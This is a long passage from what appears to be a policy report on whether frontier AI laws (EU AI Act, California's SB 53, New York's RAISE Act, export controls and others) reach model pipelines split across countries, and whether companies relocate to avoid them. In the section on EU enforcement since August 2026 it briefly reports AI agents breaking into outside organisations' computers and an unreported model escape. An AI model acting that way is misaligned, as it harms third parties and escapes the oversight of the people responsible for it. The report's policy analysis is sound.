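Training runs over the internet have been easy to notice because their organisers advertise for strangers to contribute chips. Pluralis also publishes a live dashboard. It used its own servers to admit participants, monitor the run and save copies of its progress, so a regulator would have had a company to question. The contributors are harder to identify. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants by their account numbers on a blockchain, which don't show who they were or which country they were in.

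Research on detection mostly consists of proposals. Belfield describes a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the customer's work stays confidential. But this works only in data centres that take part, and a late response could also result from heavy use other than training. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced models, lists better tracking and detection of compute among its three urgent recommendations. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, also treats verification as an unsolved problem and notes that some complex model designs make even an honest estimate hard.

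A compute threshold can cover a training run spread over several countries, but it relies mainly on the developer to report the run. That is probably enough for large companies that want to sell in Europe and California. It would do little about a developer that sells in neither place, or one that releases its weights anonymously. Epoch AI similarly concludes that as training runs over the internet grow, larger models will be able to escape rules enforced through large data centres.

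### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Critics object that compute is a poor proxy for what a model can do, since data and training methods also matter. For example, Lidin and colleagues tested several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 41.7%. Psyche Consilience, which was still being trained over the internet at the time, scored 24.2%, although it had used more than three times as much compute by the six-operations rule.

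Training methods also improve over time, so the same 10²⁵ operations produce a much more capable model in 2026 than in 2023. *Certified Safe* says that algorithms were advancing about as fast as training compute, which was growing more than fourfold a year. A model can also get better results by working longer on each answer, which adds nothing to its training compute.

Supporters can accept all of this, because regulators use the threshold only to decide whether a model deserves a closer look before anyone can test it. The EU also allows for corrections. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model isn't as capable as presumed (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can designate a model on other grounds, such as its parameter count or dataset size (Paul Weiss, *EU Commission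 publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*).

The reply is convincing for models well above the threshold, where compute is a reasonable sign that a model deserves testing. It is weaker for models below the threshold, because the Commission can designate only models it knows about, and it may never learn of an efficient developer's model. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it continues to cover only a few frontier models. But if the aim is instead to catch a fixed level of dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. It would then cover more developers, and more of the covered runs could be done on a few hundred rented chips.

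## Do frontier model laws reach a pipeline split between countries?

Regulators can use a compute threshold to identify which models to regulate, but they also need a company that is legally responsible for each model. In a split pipeline, that could be the developer, the host or the seller. This section compares different laws using a hypothetical company called Kestrel. Kestrel has its headquarters in country A, where it trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, above both the EU and Californian thresholds. It runs the model on rented servers in country B. In country C, a local partner builds the model into office software that the partner sells under its own name. Kestrel has annual revenue of $1 billion and no office outside A.

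| Law | What triggers it | Who answers for the model | What officials can obtain | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model becomes available in the EU | Kestrel, or sometimes its partner | Documents, weights, access to the hosting systems | Fine of up to 3% of turnover; removal from the market |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Kestrel | Safety plans, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Up to $1 million per violation |
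| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Kestrel | Similar plans and reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US export controls, if A is the United States | A government order | Kestrel | Whatever the government requires for a licence | Civil and criminal penalties |
| China's generative AI measures | A service for the public in mainland China | Whoever provides the service | Explanations of the training data and algorithm | Blocking or suspension |
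| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Effects on Korean users or the Korean market | Kestrel and its partner | Records and inspections | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 |

Of these triggers, only New York's reference to models developed in the state depends on where the training took place. Kestrel would therefore gain little under these laws by moving its training abroad if its headquarters and customers stayed where they were.

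### Who is the provider under the EU's AI Act?

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that placing a model on the market means first supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Downloads, cloud services and integration into an application all count, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If C is France, Kestrel's model reaches the EU market when the partner's software goes on sale there, even though the servers are in B.

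Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, Kestrel would normally be the provider of the model, and the partner the provider of the office software built on it. This holds even if Kestrel handed over the model outside the EU and the partner brought it into the EU. Freshfields reports that when several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the group's coordinator but may be the group itself.

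Kestrel can avoid these duties by giving up the European market. If a developer clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU, and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. Kestrel's partner would then have to give the Commission documentation on the design, training data and compute of a model it did not train. It would have to get the records from Kestrel or stop selling the product in the EU. European regulators would have a company within their reach, but it may know very little about the model.

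An exclusion of European use has to be genuine. Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the Commission's separate guidelines on high-risk systems discuss the limits of relying on terms of use alone. A developer that forbids European use in its contract but knowingly supplies a European seller would have a weak case.

The partner can also become a provider under the guidelines' one-third test for modified models. A third of the compute used to train Kestrel's model is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the 760 H100s in the earlier example about seven years. If the partner can't find out or estimate Kestrel's compute, the limit for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to Freshfields. The same chips would reach that in a little over four months, so a developer that keeps its compute figures secret makes its partners more likely to become providers.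 If the partner does become a provider, the European Commission expects it to document only its own changes and the new training data.

The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### When only the output reaches Europe

The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their AI system's output in the EU. Suppose a recruitment firm in B uses software to rank job applicants and emails the ranking to an employer in Lyon. The clause covers the firm and the maker of the software, although neither has put a product on sale in Europe.

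But it covers only AI systems, meaning complete applications, not the general-purpose models inside them. If Kestrel supplied only the model, the ranking in Lyon would not by itself give Kestrel any duties. Splitting the work between a model developer and a software company does narrow the law's reach here.

*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) points out that the clause is much broader than the GDPR's rules on foreign companies, and that its wording differs from the recital explaining it. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article requires only that someone uses it there. If the recruitment firm sent its ranking to a client in Brazil, which forwarded it to Lyon without warning, the article would cover the firm, but the recital suggests that it should not. The recital's version is fairer, since a company can't control everything its customers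 do, but a court may well feel bound by the article.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires Kestrel to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before its model goes on sale there. The representative must check that the technical documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A representative that has reason to think Kestrel is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

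This partly solves the problem the Commission had with Nuctech, whose records were in China, because one set of documents is already in Europe. However, Kestrel wrote those documents. The Act's fines for model providers apply to Kestrel, not its representative, so appointing one gives the Commission no assets to collect from. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't need a representative.

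The Commission can also examine the model itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, this may include access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can appoint outside experts and make the provider turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. An evaluator with this access could check whether the model on the servers is the one Kestrel documented, which an auditor who can only send queries remotely often can't do.

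These powers still don't let European officials enter the data centre in B. Kestrel has to make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, so it needs a contract that obliges its host to cooperate. The Act punishes only intentional or negligent failures, so if B's government forbade access, Kestrel could argue that it was not at fault. The Commission might reply that choosing a host in a country with a known blocking statute was negligent. No court has yet considered either argument.

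The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Kestrel, that would be about $30 million. Refusing access and giving misleading answers carry the same maximum as breaking the Act's other rules for model providers. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for ignoring the request. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach. It has five years to impose a fine. Each formal request for information restarts the clock, which helps when an investigation has to wait for foreign records, but the total can't exceed ten years unless the case goes to the EU's courts.

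Kestrel has no property in the EU, so a fine might be as hard to collect as Clearview's. The Commission's main leverage is over future sales. The partner has an office in France, where national authorities can order dangerous AI products off the market. Kestrel will probably cooperate if it earns much of its revenue through the partner.

### What the EU has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August and describes supervision until then as "very cooperative". Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, which represents DeepSeek in the EU under privacy law. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) instead dates the requests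 to 1 September, and reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

The first requests prompted by particular incidents concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape in May.

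A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, there were public records of requests for information, but none of a fine, withdrawal or recall. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

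OpenAI and Anthropic both want to keep their European customers and have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. The Commission's dealings with them are therefore little evidence of how it would fare against a developer that ignored its letters.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. Kestrel would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

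SB 53 imposes no comparable duties on the host or the partner, and it does not give any state agency a power like the European Commission's to test the weights. Officials mostly see what the developer writes. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and $1 million per violation is small for a company of Kestrel's size. If Kestrel had no assets in the United States, California would also need a foreign court to collect the money. That court would probably refuse, for the same reason American courts would refuse to collect a GDPR fine.

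This weakness seldom matters in practice, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. For these companies, California is country A, and its courts can reach their offices and managers even if they host models in Norway and sell them in Japan.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. After amendments she negotiated with the legislature, it largely follows SB 53. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Its territorial test is more explicit than California's, covering models that operate even partly in New York. If the partner sold its office software there, Kestrel's model would meet that test and the Act would apply to Kestrel.

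The federal government has tried to override state laws like these. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept laws it considered burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers have to follow SB 53 unless Congress or a court sets it aside. If that happened without a federal replacement, the United States, where most leading AI companies are based, would lose one of its few binding sets of AI safety requirements.

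Members of Congress have also proposed a stronger federal regime. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### How Washington made Anthropic withdraw two models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for giving the government early access to advanced models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a review of up to 30 days before public release, focused on models' cyber abilities and other national security concerns. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement.

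Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models, presumably because it couldn't quickly check every user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July.

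The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Anthropic said the concern was about ways of getting round the models' safety controls, and called the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used them so broadly.

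Lawyers disagree about how far the law supports the order. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*, called it "facially plausible" and said export controls can amount to a licensing regime. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the order extended laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it. That is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's long-standing opinion that renting out computing power over the internet isn't an export. The department could answer that its power over weapons-related activities doesn't depend on anything being exported, but it would then have to show that ordinary foreign users are connected to such weapons.

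The order worked at once, whatever its legal merits. If A were the United States, the Commerce Department could do the same to Kestrel with one letter to its headquarters. Kestrel controls the model and can switch it off everywhere, so the department would not have to search the servers in B or negotiate with the partner in C. No other government in these examples has as much power over the whole pipeline. Splitting the pipeline gives a developer little protection from its home country unless the developer also moves its headquarters and the people who run it.

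This power works best on closed models, since a government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A home government also acts in its own interests. C's government would have no say in the decision, even though businesses in C would lose the product. In another dispute, A might use the same influence to stop Kestrel from handing over records, as China did with Nuctech.

Using the power also has a drawback for the home country. An industry source told Axios that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that later in June, under government pressure, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of government-vetted organisations. Other American developers now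 have good reason to take part in the voluntary reviews. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to disclose how the testing framework works.

### China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They cover companies that provide the service directly or through an API (a connection that lets other software use a model), so if C were China, both Kestrel and its partner could be responsible. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Inspectors can also ask a provider to explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, which the partner could hardly do without Kestrel's help.

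If a service from abroad breaks the rules, China's internet regulator can have it blocked. Italy's privacy regulator had no comparable control over DeepSeek's website, and Berlin's depended on Apple and Google to remove the app. China can keep a foreign model away from most of its public without collecting a fine or searching an office. But blocking doesn't make the developer change the model it offers elsewhere. The measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover a Chinese developer that serves only foreign customers.

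South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Large foreign companies without a Korean address must appoint a local representative, a requirement similar to one in the EU's Act. The maximum fine of 30 million won is tiny for a company with a billion dollars in revenue, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. DeepSeek's changes in Korea suggest that the regulator may still get results through negotiation.

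### Models used only inside a company

Most of these duties begin when somebody offers a model to the public or to a customer. A developer can use a model for months before that, for example to write software or do research. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about half a year before releasing it. If Kestrel kept its next model at its headquarters in A, the partner would have nothing to sell, and regulators elsewhere might not know the model existed.

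The EU AI Act doesn't clearly cover models that haven't been released. The Commission told Soares that duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

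The Act could still apply in two ways despite the exclusion. Under the Commission's FAQ, a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service for others, or in a way that affects the rights of people in the Union. Kestrel might therefore have duties if it used an unreleased model for something essential to the product it sold in France. Apollo Research, a safety lab, argues that the Act could also apply if a company uses an AI system internally in the EU, or uses it abroad and shares the output with its staff in the EU.

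Both arguments need some connection with Europe. The lifecycle argument is convincing for a model that Kestrel later sells in the EU, because a company that must notify the Commission when it expects to cross the compute threshold has to consider its duties before launch. The argument is much weaker for a model that Kestrel never sells and uses only in A. If such a model broke into a French company's computers, French computer crime law might apply, but only after the damage was done.

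California's law deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A government then at least learns about risks from models nobody outside the company has seen. But the developer does the assessment and writes the summary, and the duty is useful mainly against companies California's courts can reach.

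### Hosts, and developers with nothing to lose

None of the frontier model laws described here gives the host in B much responsibility for Kestrel's model, even though the host has the chip records and could switch off the servers. The laws generally apply to the developer or the seller. B's government can use its ordinary powers over a local business, such as a search or a court order, but it may not know that the servers run a frontier model, and Kestrel may not have broken any of B's laws.

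A developer with no property or paying customers in the regulating country is harder still to reach. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable*, argues that offshore developers of open-source models face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the EU's rules, and that regulators can't verify what those developers declare about themselves. This is too strong for a company such as DeepSeek, which also runs an app and has changed some of its practices in Europe, but it fairly describes a group that posts weights online, sells nothing and has no reason to visit Europe. The Commission could fine such a group, but would probably collect no more than the Dutch regulator has from Clearview.

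Regulators can still act against the businesses that use such a model. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer distinguish "developer states", where companies build the most advanced models, from "deployer states", where businesses adapt and use them. They argue that even a small deployer state can enforce its rules against local businesses without foreign help, but only a handful of governments can enforce theirs against developers abroad. Local enforcement works for duties that a business can carry out itself, such as testing its software, adding safeguards or withdrawing it from sale. But like the local hosts of DeepSeek's models, Kestrel's partner can't answer for how the model was trained.

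## Do companies move parts of the pipeline to avoid regulation?

A developer has little reason to train or host a model abroad if a law applies wherever the model is sold, but more reason if the law depends on where the activity takes place, as copyright law does. It is hard to tell whether companies act on these incentives, because a country with lenient rules may also have cheap electricity, spare chips, skilled staff or willing investors.

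### Comply, evade or leave

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes the contest between governments and technology companies as a game in three steps. First, a government regulates conduct inside its own borders, where enforcement is cheapest. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to serve customers in the first country. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

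What a company does in the second step depends largely on what it sells. A carmaker that moves its factory still has to bring the cars through a port, where officials can seize them. A digital service arrives over the internet, so its maker can move part of the work abroad more cheaply. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could defend the copying as fair use, and then showed extracts to Europeans. According to Lancieri and colleagues, only the scanning could have infringed European copyright. A developer does much the same if it trains a model in a country with a generous copyright exception and sells it elsewhere.

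An appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, so in 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena wherever it is stored. The EU wrote its AI Act to cover foreign developers from the start, rather than waiting for companies to evade it.

Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond like this. They base this view on examples and did not count cases.

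Companies can also look for a government that will welcome them. The host country gains jobs and exports, while weak enforcement mostly harms people elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which has long advertised low taxes and light regulation to technology companies. In an article for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold go further, saying that these companies have captured the Irish privacy regulator. That claim is hard to reconcile with the regulator's actions against TikTok and X. Ireland's low taxes also make it difficult to know how much its regulator influenced the companies' choice of location.

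### When a large market's rules spread

Other scholars expect a large market's rules to spread beyond its borders. When the EU required USB-C sockets on phones, Apple adopted them for iPhones worldwide, although it could have kept its own connector elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. The older term "California effect" describes the same pattern among American states.

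Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* examines whether Bradford's five conditions would hold for AI rules that California might adopt. The paper dates from 2022 but was not posted until 2024.

| Condition | What it means | Rule on training data | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | Companies would lose a lot by leaving | Met | Met |
| Regulatory capacity | The government can detect and punish violations | Met | California could create an agency |
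| Preference for strict rules | Voters and lawmakers want them | Met | Not met in 2022 |
| Inelastic target | Nobody can avoid the rule by moving the thing it regulates | Met | Met, if the rule covers models wherever developers train them |
| Non-divisibility | One version for everyone costs less than two | Met | Doubtful |

Josephson estimated that a California rule on training data had about an 80% chance of spreading beyond the state. Developers train on text from all over the internet and can't pick out what Californians wrote, and training a second model for other markets would be expensive. Josephson gave a compute threshold only about a 20% chance. The public had shown no interest in one. Developers also save snapshots of a model during training, so they could sell Californians an early snapshot from below the threshold and everyone else the finished model. Josephson gave risk-based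 rules like the EU's AI Act, which was then only a proposal, about an 80% chance.

These are one person's estimates, and the low one now looks less plausible. California has since adopted a compute threshold in SB 53, and a developer could not escape its duties under that law by selling Californians an early snapshot. New York's similar RAISE Act shows that California's rules can also spread through other states' laws.

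The argument about training data works for text copied from the open web, but less well for companies that know where their users live, such as X. A large market also influences only companies that want to sell there, and Clearview does not want to.

Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the AI Act will become a world standard. They think governments consider AI too important to let another country write the rules, and they expect mostly separate national regimes with occasional cooperation between allies. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, considers a more cooperative possibility, in which the Act is one of several approaches that interact.

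The United States has pushed back directly against European rules. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that in July 2026 President Trump announced a trade investigation into the EU's treatment of American companies, under the same law used to impose tariffs on China in 2018. That dispute was about competition law, but tariffs could make AI rules costly for the EU too.

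### What studies of relocation have found

The most direct evidence on motive comes from interviews. For the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026), the consultancy EY contacted 440 young companies that had moved at least partly abroad. Most were in digital technology, and nearly all were founded in the EU. EY interviewed 91 of them and used 71 of the interviews. Of those 71 companies, 55 had gone to the United States and 13 to the United Kingdom.

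Founders moved mainly for access to customers and funding. They also wanted more flexible regulation, but part of their complaint was that rules differ between EU countries, rather than that they are too strict. Some moved because American investors prefer companies incorporated under a familiar legal system.

All 71 companies moved only part of their operations and kept their research and development in the EU. They typically set up a holding company and hired a sales team in the United States. A company trying to escape European rules on how it builds its products would have moved its engineers first. The sample isn't representative, though, and it has no comparison group of companies that stayed. It also covers biotechnology and clean technology, and the moves took place between 2010 and 2024, mostly before the AI Act.

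Investors responded to regulation more clearly than these companies did. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study of 97,717 investment deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The drop was sharpest for companies that depended on data. European investors did not cut their investment significantly, and the drop in American investment shrank over time. Two of the four researchers had support from the Data Catalyst Institute. The study is good evidence that a privacy law can make it harder for companies to raise money, but it did not track where companies kept their servers or trained their models.

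*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) looked instead for a fall in inventions, using 4.7 million European patent applications. It found no absolute decline in the relevant fields after the GDPR, the EU's climate programme or the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. AI patent applications from the EU grew by 98% around the time of that proposal, compared with 79% for the United States. However, the comparison has only one year of data after the proposal and none from after the Act became law in 2024.

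Tomić and Dragičević also tested the claim that European researchers invent things for American companies to patent. They counted about 77 AI patents' worth of European inventions filed by American applicants in 2022, and about 98 patents' worth of American inventions filed by European applicants. They present this as evidence against a brain drain. But they classified inventors by where they lived, so a researcher who had moved from Paris to San Francisco counted as American. This makes the counts weak evidence of how many researchers left Europe.

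They also found that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between European and American research spending. They used a general index of product market regulation, which can't isolate the effect of AI rules.

Some companies may even gain from strict rules they already know how to follow. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, examined share prices around the time the AI Act was proposed. Companies with a larger presence in the EU and faster AI hiring had better returns than others. Investors apparently saw experience with European regulators as an advantage, which would give such companies a reason to stay, but the companies may have seen things differently.

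None of these studies would detect a company that chose a lenient country from the start. The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun argues that this is common, writing in the Berkman Klein Center's *Silicon Valley Effect* (2025) that major AI companies experiment on vulnerable people in countries with permissive rules. A company can do this without moving its headquarters or engineers, so a count of relocations would miss it.

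The location of data centres can wrongly suggest that a company is avoiding regulation. Josephson noted in 2022 that Google listed no data centres in California but had two just over the border in Nevada and another in Oregon. These data centres were there before California had a compute threshold, so their location isn't evidence that Google was avoiding SB 53.

Better evidence would be a company that moved the regulated activity soon after a rule changed, while similar companies not covered by the rule didn't move theirs. The closest examples are the Chinese companies that rented restricted Nvidia chips abroad.

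### Products held back from Europe

Some companies respond to a rule by delaying a product or keeping it out of the market. Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta both withheld new AI models from Europe, citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When a company withholds a product, people in that market avoid its risks but also lose its benefits. If the company instead splits its pipeline to evade the rule, people there still get the product, but without the protection the rule was meant to give.

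An opinion piece from the FII Institute (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported delayed launches and a third reported removing features to comply with rules. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the combined figure can't show how much of the delay the Act caused. Companies that dislike a rule also have a reason to blame it for delays it didn't cause.

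Companies may delay an AI product because of a law that isn't about AI. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) says that Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure how to comply with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Weakening the AI Act would not have sped up that launch.

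A delay can still be a success for the regulator, as when Meta added privacy protections before training on Europeans' posts. If Meta had moved the training to another country and carried on, the Irish regulator would have gained nothing from the delay.

### Manus's move to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese start-up founded in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In May 2025, it raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), it then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and reincorporated in Singapore, a move that got round American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies.

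The company therefore had a regulatory reason to leave China, but the rules it avoided were American. Being based in Singapore also made the company easier to sell to an American buyer. Meta bought it on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon after the announcement. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). But China's National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds.

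Meta complied, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind down their use of the product, while Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August, Manus announced it would become independent again. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus also planned to delete some users' data from after the acquisition, citing "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" without naming them.

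The founders were back in charge by September. Who would own the company was still undecided, and there was talk of the Chinese company Tencent becoming its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

After Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore, China still had a claim based on where the founders and the technology came from, and it could enforce that claim even though the buyer, Meta, was in California. The claim was probably easier to enforce because Meta and the founders had interests in China to protect. A company with no remaining ties to its home country might have been able to ignore such an order.

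Manus kept some of what it had gained by moving, since it still operates from Singapore and serves customers around the world. China made it reverse a sale, which is easier to check than whether a company has followed rules on training or safety. The case therefore doesn't prove that China could audit Manus's systems in Singapore. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls the reversal rare, so other companies may not expect the same treatment. But Chinese founders who hope to sell to an American company now have to consider that China may reverse the sale even if their company is based abroad.

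### The warning that companies will leave

Companies and trade associations often tell lawmakers that strict rules will drive AI development abroad. The App Association, an industry group, warns in *Antitrust at a Crossroads* that if the United States copies European rules, "capital and talent will migrate to more innovation-friendly jurisdictions". ITIF, a Washington think tank, says that rules aimed at American companies help their Chinese rivals. Some people outside the industry share the concern. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called in 2025 for a pause in the AI Act until its risks were better understood, according to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*.

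Critics reply that such warnings serve to prevent regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that technology companies prefer freedom to accountability and that politicians like the simple story of a race with China. Abiri also argues that weakening safety rules to go faster would not secure a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is a better response to the claim about losing the race than to the claim about relocation. Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, but this is too general, since American investment in European start-ups fell after the GDPR.

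A company's warning that regulation will cause it to relocate work can be both self-serving and true. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "regulatory capture" for cases where industry influence leads to policy that harms the public interest. By that definition, lobbying about relocation could be capture if companies exaggerate the danger and lawmakers drop a useful rule as a result, but not if the danger is real and lawmakers weigh it properly.

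California is a partial test of whether AI companies move to avoid regulation. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies pressed the governor into vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024 by citing the international AI race. The state later adopted SB 53, and the leading developers have kept their headquarters there. But SB 53 requires little of them, and they might react differently to a law that could stop a launch. They would also gain little by leaving, because the law applies wherever they train their models.

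When a company warns that it will move because of a rule, lawmakers can judge the warning partly by whether moving would let it avoid the rule. The warning is more credible against a restriction on copying works for training than against a condition of sale. A developer can avoid the restriction by copying the works in another country, but to avoid a condition of sale it would also have to give up its customers where the rule applies.

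OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a threat of that second kind in May 2023, when he said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, which had just set up its Irish subsidiary, stayed and later signed the EU's code of practice. Altman may have been bluffing, or his threat may have helped soften the law enough for OpenAI to accept it. Lancieri and colleagues report that European companies used similar arguments about international competition to shape the Act as legislators drafted it.

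## What can regulators do, alone and together?

A company's threat to leave a country is weaker if the regulator can still act against something the company leaves behind, such as its customers, its distributor, an office or its directors' property.

### What one country can do alone

| Measure | It works if | Who can get round it, or bears its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising local customers | The company needs local businesses or agencies to use its product | A company that sells only abroad; local businesses lose a tool |
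| Notices to app stores | The store has a local office and the breach is easy to see | People who use the website or already have the app |
| Orders to hosts | The model runs on servers in the country | A developer that rents servers elsewhere; local hosts lose business |
| Orders to payment firms | Local users pay for the service | A free service |
| Liability for directors | The directors visit the country or own property there | Directors who stay away |
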